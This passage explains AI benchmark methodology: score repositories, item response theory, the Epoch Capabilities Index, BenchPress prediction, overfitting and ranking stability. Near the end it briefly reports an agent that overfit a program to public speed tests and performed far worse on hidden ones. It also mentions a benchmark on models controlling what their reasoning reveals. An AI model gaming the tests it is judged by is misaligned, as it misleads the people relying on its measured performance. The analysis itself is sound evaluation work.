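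Many records also lack the settings needed to judge whether two scores are comparable. When Batzner and colleagues gave each of the 31 formats equal weight, only 23% of results included the temperature, 23% included the maximum reply length, and 27% named the service that ran the model. Without this weighting, only about 2% named the service, because the largest sources rarely record it. The format lets contributors leave such fields empty. Requiring them would have produced cleaner data but excluded most existing results.

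The project's main potential benefit is saving money. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing all the runs in the repository would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, or a few dollars per result. They call this conservative because it leaves out agents, repeated runs and failed attempts. But nobody would want to rerun every result, as many are for obscure models, so the actual saving depends on how often researchers would otherwise have repeated a test. Reusing a score also doesn't replicate it, so any mistake in the original run carries over to every study that reuses the result.

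### What a rerun of HELM results found

The format makes such mistakes easier to find when someone does repeat a test. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 of HELM's benchmarks, converted HELM's official records and their own into the common format, and compared the scores item by item.

On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched. The remaining differences are consistent with the randomness in how models generate text. Two other benchmarks had more serious problems. On a test of reasoning in natural language, HELM's official records contained empty responses from the open model Pythia, each scored as zero. In the rerun, Pythia produced real answers and scored low but above zero, so the official zeros came from a fault in running the model.

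On Entity Matching, in which a model decides whether two product descriptions refer to the same item, the official run and the rerun shared no examples. Both followed the same HELM instructions, but the order of rows in the underlying data had changed, so the software selected different examples. Anyone who compared only the two average scores would have thought both runs measured the same test.

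Batzner and colleagues could trace these problems because HELM had published its prompts and responses along with the scores. Some smaller disagreements remained. A comparison may not show why results differ if the original records lack details of how the model was run.

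## Can scores from different benchmarks be combined statistically?

Score pooling combines existing scores from different benchmarks in one statistical model. It can compare AI models that share no benchmark and predict scores that nobody has measured. The predictions are typically wrong by about 5 percentage points, which is accurate enough to tell a strong model from a mediocre one but often not to separate the leading models, whose scores are closer together.

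### Item response theory

Most pooling methods build on item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. It estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the record of who answered what correctly. The two-parameter version uses this formula:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. When ability is one unit above difficulty, it is 73% if a is 1 and 88% if a is 2. If every question has a discrimination of 1, the formula becomes the Rasch model, which Truong and colleagues used to find faulty questions.

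The formula also shows which questions are worth asking. If p is the chance of a correct answer, then:

information from one question = a² × p(1 − p)

The standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With a discrimination of 1, a question that a model has an even chance of answering correctly provides 0.25 units of information, and one that it answers correctly 98% of the time provides about 0.02. It takes about 13 of these easy questions to match one question with even odds, so a long but saturated benchmark adds much less information than an equally long one at the model's level.

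### Comparing two models through a third

Suppose Larch has a score only on benchmark A, and another model, Birch, has a score only on benchmark B. A third model, Oak, has scores on both, so it can serve as an anchor (a model or item that two tests share).

| Model | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Larch | 80% | – |
| Oak | 70% | 40% |
| Birch | – | 60% |

Each benchmark has 500 items, and for simplicity all items in a benchmark are equally difficult and have a discrimination of 1. Turning the formula round gives a model's ability relative to the benchmark's difficulty:

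ability − difficulty = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The right-hand side is called the log-odds of the score. On benchmark A, it is 1.39 for Larch and 0.85 for Oak, so Larch is 0.54 units ahead of Oak. On benchmark B, it is 0.41 for Birch and −0.41 for Oak, so Birch is 0.81 units ahead of Oak. Birch therefore leads Larch by 0.27 units, even though its published score is 20 points lower. The formula predicts that Birch would score about 84% on benchmark A.

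This estimate contains the sampling error of all four scores:

standard error of a log-odds ≈ 1 / √( n × p(1 − p) )

Adding the four variances gives Birch's lead a standard error of 0.20 and a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.66, so Larch may still be the better model. If the two models had instead scored 80% and 84% on benchmark A, the standard error would have been 0.17.

Longer chains are less precise, because each link brings in two more scores. If every link has a standard error of 0.14 and the errors are independent, then:

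standard error of the chain = 0.14 × √(number of links)

A comparison through a chain of four links has a standard error of 0.28, and one through nine links has a standard error of 0.42. Making a four-link comparison as precise as a single-link one would take four times as many items on every benchmark in the chain.

The calculation assumed that both benchmarks have the same discrimination, which cannot be confirmed with one anchor. This is often a bigger problem than sampling error. If benchmark B had a discrimination of 2, Birch's lead over Oak would shrink to 0.41 units, and Larch would lead Birch by 0.13. A second anchor would help. If the two anchors were 0.5 log-odds units apart on benchmark A and 1.0 apart on benchmark B, this would suggest that benchmark B discriminates twice as sharply.

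The anchor may also have an unusual score on one benchmark. Suppose a formatting fault lowered Oak's score on benchmark B from 47% to 40%. Correcting it would erase Birch's lead over Larch, although neither model's own score would change. Adding more items would not reveal the fault, but using several anchors would reduce its effect. Adding anchors cannot correct for a benchmark that happens to suit Larch, because Larch has no other score.

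### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same formula to whole benchmarks, treating each one as if it were a single question:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which serves as its discrimination. Because the method uses whole benchmarks, Epoch AI can include the many tests that have no published item-level results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* introduced the method and fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

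Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a gentle slope, and the puzzle collection ARC-AGI has a steep one:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

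Near the middle of the curve, one ECI point is worth about 2 percentage points on WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI.

The scale is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling both and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two.

A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, because scores near the extremes provide little information about ability. Similarly, if nearly every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark, the data show that the benchmark is hard but not how hard. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that the method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

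Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents the current version, which estimates a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so that an erratic test has less influence. Epoch AI had previously calculated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. On data from 1 September 2026, that method gave these results for the four highest-ranked models:

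| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |

All four are within 1.4 points of one another, and each interval is about 6 points wide. The best models have been improving by about 14 points a year, so the gap between first and fourth place is about five weeks of progress. Two models may still be distinguishable even if their intervals overlap. If both were tested on the same benchmark and its slope is uncertain, that uncertainty shifts their scores together and partly cancels out in the difference. One advantage of the Bayesian version is that it can compare two models directly in this way.

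The index is more useful for measuring larger gaps between models. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models in 2026 trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index is less useful for models with few informative scores, such as Qwen3-Max, whose interval ran from 140.5 to 157.8, more than a year of progress at the frontier.

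### What a single capability number leaves out

A single score cannot show that a model is strong in one field and weak in another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led with 167 to Astra's 164. Astra scored 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone.

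All of a developer's models can share such strengths. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. If a Claude model were the only anchor between a coding benchmark and an image benchmark, Claude's uneven performance would bias the link.

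An ECI score also has no direct meaning outside the index. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts it with the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take humans. The ECI isn't tied to human working time, so it can include many more benchmarks but is harder to interpret. The two measures agree fairly well. Capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone.

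A score that agrees with another test is still not evidence that a model is useful at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of the ECI.

### Predicting missing scores with BenchPress

BenchPress, the prediction method in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, assumes that a few hidden factors account for most of the pattern in benchmark scores. Each model has a value for every factor, and each benchmark has weights for how much each factor matters to its scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos developed the method on their filtered matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks.

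To choose the number of factors, the researchers hid some known scores and predicted them with different numbers. Two factors gave the smallest error. They then looked at groups of models that had all taken the same benchmarks, where no scores were missing:

| Shared benchmarks | Models | Variation explained by one factor | By two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
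| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because two factors always explain much of the variation in a table this small. Six models can differ in at most five independent ways, so the two largest factors must explain at least 40% of the variation. With random scores on 13 benchmarks, they would explain about two thirds. The prediction test is stronger evidence, but it shows only that two factors predict best with the available data. Including a real third factor that affects a few rarely reported benchmarks could make predictions worse if there were too few scores to estimate it.

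The first factor resembles general capability. All 133 benchmarks have positive weights on it, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 score highest. The second places coding and long-document tasks towards one end and web search and competition mathematics towards the other. Earlier studies of other collections found different numbers of factors. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, one study found three among 27 HELM tasks, and in another a single factor explained 85% of the variation across 12 benchmarks and 591 models.

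BenchPress predicts a missing score in four steps:

1. It converts percentage scores to log-odds, so that a rise from 95% to 98% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 53%.
2. It rescales each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. It estimates the factors from the known scores and calculates the missing ones.
4. It converts the results back to the original scale.

The formula in the third step is:

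predicted score = overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The offsets show how far a model or benchmark is from the overall average. Each model has its own u values, and each benchmark has its own v values. BenchPress chooses them to minimise the squared errors on known scores, with a penalty on large values to avoid fitting noise. It improves the model values while holding the benchmark values fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats.

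Suppose Larch has an offset of 0.5 and u values of 0.4 and 0.5, and a benchmark has v values of 0.3 and 0.4. The rescaling makes the overall average and the benchmark offset zero, so the prediction is 0.5 + (0.4 × 0.3) + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.82. If the benchmark's log-odds have an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, this prediction converts to a score of about 73%. Without the two factor terms, the predicted score would be about 67%.

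### How accurate are the predictions?

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 percentage points. GPT-5.5 had a similar median error, 4.7 points, when they gave it scores from five similar models without naming any models or benchmarks. With the real names, its median error fell to 3.5 points, possibly because it had memorized some published results.

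The researchers also searched for a small set of benchmarks that would predict the rest, adding one at a time whichever benchmark reduced the error most. The first five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces (a programming-contest rating), MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, with a reported median error of 3.93 points. A cheaper set, which kept GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro but replaced the others with a coding test and two mathematics tests, had a median error of 4.55 points.

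Both figures count the scores on the chosen benchmarks themselves as perfect predictions. If all 84 models had scores on all five benchmarks in the main set, those scores would make up 16% of the total, and only about 40% of the real predictions would have errors below 3.93 points. The researchers also chose the benchmarks using the same matrix on which they measured the error, so the same five may predict future models' scores less accurately.

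A test on 27 newly released models was more realistic, because BenchPress could use only older models' scores and a few scores from the new model. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These medians understate the prediction error, most of all with ten known scores, because known scores were again counted as predictions with zero error. If a model had 30 published scores and BenchPress was given ten of them, only a quarter of the 20 actual predictions would have errors below the reported median.

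For many decisions, the order of two models matters more than their exact scores. BenchPress correctly ordered 92.1% of pairs whose true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, and 83.8% of all pairs. These figures and the published numbers of pairs imply that it correctly ordered only about 56% of pairs with a gap under five points, which is little better than chance. The 56% is a rough estimate because the other two percentages are medians across benchmarks.

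A simple calculation gives a similar picture. If prediction errors follow a normal distribution with a median size of 4.6 points, and the errors for two models are unrelated, the chance of putting the two in the right order is:

| True gap | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 54% |
| 3 points | 62% |
| 5 points | 70% |
| 10 points | 85% |

Gaps between the top models are often at the small end of this range. In October 2026, the three leading models on the composite index from Artificial Analysis (2026) scored 58, 57 and 55, and Google's best model scored 50. Gaps on individual benchmarks can be larger than gaps in an average, but a method with a typical error of 4.6 points is poorly suited to deciding which of the top three is best at a task.

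Prediction errors were smaller when the benchmark and the model both had many known scores, and when the matrix contained similar benchmarks and models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used factors like these, along with disagreement between several prediction methods, to estimate the risk of each prediction. Among the 20% of predictions with the lowest estimated risk, the median error was 1.8 points.

### Testing fewer items

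Researchers can also save money by running part of a benchmark and estimating the full score. Early studies did this with fixed subsets. According to *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Perlitz and colleagues showed in 2024 that a version of HELM one-hundredth the size would rank models almost as reliably. With randomly chosen items, a hundredfold cut makes the standard error ten times as large, so the ranking can stay reliable only if most of the models' scores are far apart.

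Other researchers chose the items more carefully. In 2024, tinyBenchmarks used item response theory to find informative items, and MetaBench later preserved the overall conclusions of six benchmarks with 3% of their items. Most such methods require item-level results from many earlier models. They also depend on new models behaving like old ones, but every model of 2026 may correctly answer an item that separated the models of 2024.

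Testers can update a shortened test through fixed-parameter calibration. They estimate the difficulty and discrimination of some anchor items once and then hold these values constant. Several new models answer both the anchor items and the items of a new benchmark. Testers use the anchor results to place the models on the old scale, then use those positions to estimate how difficult the new items are. Existing scores stay the same. By contrast, Epoch AI re-estimates the whole ECI when new data arrive, so a model's value can shift even if it has no new results. However, fixed-parameter calibration lets mistakes in the anchors persist. If anchor items leak into training data, newer models will seem more able than they are, and the new benchmark will seem harder than it is.

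All these methods work best when models have answered the same items, but often they haven't. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined item-level results for 165 models in Every Eval Ever and found that 59% of model pairs had no benchmark in common. Its method compares the models' answers to similar questions instead of identical ones. It converts every question and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and gives more weight to pairs of answers whose questions are close in meaning. It then places models that answer similar questions in similar ways near each other on a map, and estimates a model's missing score from the scores of other models on that map.

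Helm and colleagues tested this on 45 models and 16 tasks from the same repository, hiding on average half the tasks for each model. The average error was 7.0 percentage points, compared with 9.6 for a method that uses only the scores, as BenchPress does. On 93 models from HELM Lite, the two methods' errors were almost equal, at 10.4 and 10.5 points. Reading the answers helped most when data were scarce. With only ten models and a fifth of the tasks, it reduced the error on the HELM data from 20.8 to 17.1 points, which is still too large for most comparisons.

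A model's actual answers to a few questions can be more informative than any of these estimates. On the HELM tasks, averaging a model's results on eight questions gave an error of 9.2 points, compared with 10.9 for the new method alone using the same eight answers. Combining the new method with other estimates reduced the error to 7.3 points.

### When scores are missing for a reason

Researchers test prediction methods by hiding published scores, so these tests cannot measure how accurately the methods predict scores that developers withheld. In the earlier example, Larch's developer published the best six of ten results. If Larch's scores vary around the level its general ability implies, with a standard deviation of 7 points, the six published scores will average about 4 points above that level and the four unpublished scores about 6 points below it. A method that treats the published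 scores as representative will overestimate the missing ones by about 10 points.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report scores selectively. To reduce this bias, it adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad scores. Developers can also train models specifically for popular benchmarks. Epoch AI reports some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the true gap between open and closed models would be larger than the gap in their ECI scores.

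Like a simple average, pooling can count one ability twice. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves and entered both in the original ECI model, that benchmark would have almost double the influence. This distorts the results less because benchmarks correlate highly, even across categories. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories, although some pairs may have had as few as five models in common.

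### A predicted score is not a measurement

A prediction for Larch on a benchmark it has never taken combines Larch's results on other benchmarks with other models' results on that one. It contains no information about how Larch handles that benchmark's items. If Larch has an unusual fault, such as failing whenever a question contains a table, the prediction will be the same as for an otherwise identical model without the fault.

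This matters most for properties that are weakly related to general capability. In the BenchPress matrix, a benchmark listed only as "Safety" has one of the five weakest weights on the main factor. Safety benchmarks do not share a single factor of their own either, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found. Rare failures are even harder to predict from other scores, since a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts and one that fails once in 10,000 can score almost identically on everything else.

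Zeng and Papailiopoulos similarly distinguish a predictable benchmark from an unnecessary one, since running a predictable benchmark can still reveal where a model fails or whether it has seen the questions before. Predictions can help evaluators decide which tests to run first. If BenchPress predicts 75% for Larch with low estimated risk and the measured score is 50%, the difference is a reason to look for a broken harness, a faulty answer key or a real weakness in the model.

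## Would fewer benchmarks give more reliable conclusions?

Using more benchmarks usually helps show which of two models is better overall, provided both are tested on the same ones. Using fewer helps when the question is narrower, or when each benchmark is expensive to set up or badly made.

### The argument for concentrating effort

The argument for fewer benchmarks is that researchers should choose a few good ones and run every model on them, for three reasons. Testing budgets are limited, so a new benchmark takes money and attention away from older ones. Shared tests allow paired comparisons, which are more precise than unpaired ones. Tests with more users also have more people looking for errors in them.

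Budgets are limited. Running all of HELM on a single model could cost more than $10,000 or take more than 4,000 GPU hours, according to Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*. Developers also run the same tests many times while training a model, as *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* points out.

When the budget is tight, Perlitz and colleagues recommend cutting test items and call dropping whole datasets "ill-advised". They took HELM's results for 37 models and simulated different choices that its designers could have made. When they redrew the 16 core scenarios at random, the ranking and the winner often changed. Redrawing only the test items hardly changed the overall ranking, although the top two models still could not be told apart reliably. The chance that two top models would swap places fell from 22% to 14% when HELM's 40 component datasets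 were counted separately instead of being grouped into 16 scenarios.

Shared tests also have a real advantage, but it doesn't depend on having few of them. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, distinguishes relative error, which changes the order of the things being compared, from absolute error, which also includes anything that raises or lowers all the scores together. A benchmark's difficulty moves all the scores on it together, so it cancels out when two models are compared on the same benchmarks, whether they share three or 30.

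The evidence that popular benchmarks get more checking is weaker, since some of them went years without a thorough audit. Organisations can also pay for checking instead of waiting for users to do it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) advertised a job for a researcher to publish critiques and reviews of AI benchmarks. A paid reviewer can examine benchmarks that few people use, but not hundreds of new ones a year.

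### How to spend 3,000 items

Suppose an evaluator can afford to give each of two models 3,000 items, and wants to estimate the average gap between them across a broad range of tasks. The items can come from any number of equally long benchmarks. Two things make the estimate uncertain:

- The true gap differs between benchmarks, because one model may be better at coding and the other at law. Call the standard deviation of this gap t.
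- Within a benchmark, the result differs between items. Call the standard deviation of the gap on a single item s.

If both models take the same K benchmarks with N items in total, averaging divides the first variance by K and the second by N:

variance of the average gap = t²/K + s²/N

Let t be 5 percentage points and s be 40, which fits two models that get different results on about 16% of items. With three benchmarks of 1,000 items each, the variance is 25/3 + 1,600/3,000, or 8.9, so the standard error is 3.0 points. With 30 benchmarks of 100 items each, the standard error is 1.2 points. Even an unlimited number of items in the three benchmarks would only reduce their standard error from 3.0 to 2.9 points.

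The result is very different if the two models take different benchmarks, because difficulty no longer cancels out. Let u be the standard deviation of difficulty across benchmarks:

variance of the average gap = (2u² + t²)/K + 2s²/N

Here K and N are the numbers of benchmarks and items that each model takes, and s is the spread of one model's results, which is also about 40 points for a model scoring 80%. If difficulty varies by 15 points, the standard errors are:

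| Benchmarks per model | Same benchmarks | Different benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 points | 21.8 points |
| 3 | 3.0 points | 12.6 points |
| 10 | 1.7 points | 7.0 points |
| 30 | 1.2 points | 4.1 points |
| 100 | 0.9 points | 2.4 points |

Comparing models on the same three benchmarks is more precise than testing each model on a different set of 30. Each set would need about 60 benchmarks to match that precision. For broad comparisons, a lack of shared benchmarks is therefore much more harmful than a large number of benchmarks.

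Most real cases fall in between. Suppose two models have each taken 30 benchmarks of 100 items, but only five of the benchmarks are common to both. Comparing their overall averages gives a standard error of 3.8 points. Using only the five shared benchmarks gives 2.9, so the comparison is more precise without each model's other 25 scores.

### How realistic is the calculation?

Whether fewer benchmarks would give more reliable conclusions depends on how much the gap between systems truly varies from task to task. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025), a study of multilingual evaluation, found that differences between languages accounted for most of the variance in leaderboard-style averages. In that case, adding languages would improve reliability more than adding items in the same languages.

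*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) seems to show the opposite, but its analysis estimates one model's accuracy rather than the gap between two models, where differences in item difficulty largely cancel out. On MMLU, it found that differences between items within a category accounted for 72% of the variance, and differences between categories for only 8%.

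The formula also assumes that the benchmarks are independent, but many are not. Suppose the deviations on any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.2. Going from three benchmarks to 30 then reduces the standard error only from 3.5 to 2.5 points, and adding more similar benchmarks cannot bring it below about 2.2.

Some evidence suggests that adding similar tasks makes AI agent evaluations more reliable only up to a limit. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates that even infinitely many such tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the remaining uncertainty came from the scaffold, so the study recommends spending money on testing more scaffolds once tasks are no longer the main source of error.

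Using very few benchmarks also makes it hard to know how uncertain the result is, because the evaluator has to estimate t from the same data. With three benchmarks, the usual threshold for significance rises from 1.96 standard errors to 4.30, so the measured gap would typically have to be about 13 points to be significant. With 30 benchmarks, the threshold is 2.05 and the gap only has to be about 2.4 points.

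### When fewer benchmarks are better

Concentrating items in one benchmark is the right choice for a narrow question. If a law firm only wants to know which model is better at one kind of contract review, it doesn't matter how the gap varies across other tasks. Putting all 3,000 items into a benchmark for that task gives a standard error of 0.7 points and a minimum detectable effect of about 2 points. If the firm spread the items across 30 benchmarks, only 100 would test contract review, and the minimum detectable effect for that task would be about 11 points.

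Fixed costs also favour fewer benchmarks. Someone has to install each one, learn its quirks and check the scoring. Let F be this cost, expressed as the number of items that the same money would pay for. The most precise design then has:

items per benchmark = (s/t) × √F

With the same s and t as before, s/t is 8. If setting up each benchmark uses as much of the budget as running 100 items, the ideal length is 80 items, and a budget equivalent to 3,000 items covers about 17 benchmarks, with a standard error of 1.6 points. Setting up thirty benchmarks would use the whole budget and leave nothing for running items. Three benchmarks would be the best choice only if setting up each one used as much of the budget as running about 650 to 900 items.

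The fixed effort of setting up a benchmark may be falling. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, an interview with two of its benchmark developers, discusses how AI can speed up benchmark building. Less set-up work per benchmark favours a larger number of shorter tests.

A stronger argument for using fewer benchmarks is that a team can check the quality of each one. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) cites a study in which about 20% of the examples from several language-inference datasets were significantly ambiguous. A team may therefore draw more reliable conclusions from three benchmarks it has checked carefully than from 30 it hasn't checked.

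That depends on whether the faults all favour the same model. If they favour different models at random, they increase t, but averaging over many benchmarks still reduces their effect. In the example above, three checked benchmarks would give a better estimate only if the unchecked ones varied about three times as much as the checked ones. But if the same answer format puts one model at a disadvantage on all 30, the average will be biased against that model, even if it is precise.

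### What a small set would miss

A small common set can't cover every specialised use. Epoch AI wants benchmarks to show, among other things, whether AI can guide a less-skilled technician through repairing a machine on a factory floor. Scores on mathematics and coding may correlate with that ability, but they would not show whether a model misreads photographs of machine parts. If the common set consisted of the most popular tests, it would probably also leave out most languages. In Solanke's catalogue, 165 of the 195 safety benchmarks are only in English.

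New risks create the same problem. Solanke finds that the best-known safety benchmarks mostly cover familiar risks, while newer or more specialised tests cover several risks that matter when companies deploy models. For example, CoT-Control tests whether a model can control what it reveals in its written reasoning. A benchmark that scores only final answers can't measure this.

A larger set of benchmarks also limits the effect of contamination or training for specific tests. If a leak raises Larch's score on one benchmark by 12 points, its average rises by 4 points over three benchmarks but only 0.4 points over 30. A developer with enough resources to train for three specific tests could raise every score in the smaller set but only a tenth of the scores in the larger one. This protection works only if the developer has to publish all the results, since more benchmarks also give it more results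 to choose from.

The choice of tests also affects what people work on. In 1987, the US defence research agency DARPA ran its first benchmark on speech-to-text. The leading AI systems failed to beat simple statistical methods, and the result helped bring on a long slump in AI research and funding, according to Quanta Magazine. A badly chosen benchmark can redirect much more work if the whole field relies on only a few.

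### Does heavy use wear out a shared test?

If hundreds of teams keep adjusting their models to score better on the same items, the models may improve on those items without improving at the task. This is called adaptive overfitting, and in theory it could be severe. Dehghani and colleagues explain that a designer who sees earlier models' scores on a test can use them to inflate the next model's score. After i attempts on a test of N items, the inflation could be on the order of √(i/N), or about 10 percentage points for 100 attempts on 10,000 items.

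In practice, researchers found much less overfitting on the image benchmarks of the 2010s. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two of the most used benchmarks of that period. They took images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and ran models from about a decade of research on both the old and new test sets.

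Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test. Chance could explain only about 1 point. The models with the highest original scores tended to lose the least. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an early neural network fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. If overfitting were responsible, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning on the old tests.

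Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were probably slightly harder. When they used only the easiest images they had collected, they reproduced the original ImageNet scores almost exactly.

The order of the models barely changed, partly because their original ImageNet scores varied so widely, from 21% to 83%. Small leads at the top were less stable. The top model on the original test dropped to third on the new one, and the fourth-placed model, originally 0.4 points behind it, moved up to first, although both scored 72.2% on the new test.

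*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, a larger study by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, covered 120 competitions on the website Kaggle, each with at least 1,000 entries. While a competition is running, Kaggle scores each entry on one part of the test data and shows only that score. It uses a hidden part to decide the winner. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores and found little overfitting. Even among the best entries, the effect was usually less than 1 percentage point of accuracy.

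One of the exceptions was a competition with only 90 items in its public test. Another had about 4,000 recordings, but they came from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues note that such tests are noisier and easier to overfit. This is relevant to current benchmarks because some, such as a mathematics contest with 30 problems, are even smaller.

The results may be generally good partly because competing models are often alike, as the title of *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) indicates. Luck then adds less to the best score, as it does with related variants of one model. But these studies may not cover current practice. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), developers commonly tune every model in a comparison on the test itself, but earlier research had not isolated the effect of doing so.

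AI agents may also make overfitting much easier. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu describes having an agent spend a month writing a program that searches text for patterns. The program became 1.4 times as fast as a leading competitor on a large public set of speed tests. On a second set that the agent hadn't used, it was 10 times slower, and some tests took too long to finish. The program generalised somewhat better after Luu told the agent that a hidden set of tests would also count. This is one case about software speed, not a study of language models, but it suggests that a large public test set no longer does much to prevent overfitting by itself.

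### Do rankings survive when scores do not?

The strongest evidence for relying on a few benchmarks is that different image benchmarks tended to rank models in the same order. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that accuracy often fails to carry over even between similar datasets, but rankings carry over surprisingly well. He therefore calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

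*ImageNot* (2024) tested this idea with a dataset designed to be as different from ImageNet as possible while matching its size. The main ImageNet-era model designs, trained from scratch on this dataset, ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. If this held for all AI models, the field could learn which methods are better from a few imperfect benchmarks.

Hardt doesn't think it holds for language models as companies release them. Image researchers trained their models on the same data, but language-model developers each choose their own, and some of it resembles the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It isn't cheating, because the developer need not have used the test questions. But a model trained on many similar questions may outscore a better model that wasn't.

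Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this advantage. Before testing 61 open models on each of 24 benchmarks, they gave every model the same extra training on that benchmark's own training questions. Without the extra training, Kendall's tau between pairs of benchmarks averaged 0.52, which means two benchmarks ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order. With it, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs. Tau between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

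This result supports Hardt's view that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks. But it describes what a model can achieve after training, which is more useful to a company that plans to adapt a model than to someone choosing a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues used models with at most 14 billion parameters and left out some benchmarks on which the extra training didn't work properly, such as those where many models failed to improve.

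The method also takes a lot of compute. Trying three training settings for every combination of model and benchmark took nearly 4,400 training runs. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) presents a version that needs no separate training questions and produced similar agreement between rankings. This version still requires training every model, which outsiders often can't do with closed models.

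Hardt's other concern is that language-model leaderboards combine many different tasks into one ranking. Zhang and Hardt found a trade-off between variety and stability. This is compatible with the budget calculation, in which more benchmarks give a steadier result, because variety increases t while adding benchmarks increases K. If a more varied collection doubles t from 5 to 10 points, it needs four times as many benchmarks to keep t²/K the same.

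Even a stable overall ranking may not suit every user. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) argues for replacing a single global ranking with a few rankings, each for a different group of users. But each ranking would then have less data. Splitting the same number of votes equally among five groups makes each group's standard errors about 2.2 times as large.

Some decisions require more than a ranking. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* compares a benchmark that guides research to a compass, which only has to point in the right direction. It compares a benchmark that supports a final judgement to a certificate, which also has to state the right level. Knowing that Larch is safer than its rivals doesn't show whether it is safe enough to release. If a regulator allows at most one failure in 1,000 prompts, evidence that rankings are stable doesn't help, because the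 evaluator has to measure the failure rate itself.

### Designs that combine overlap with variety

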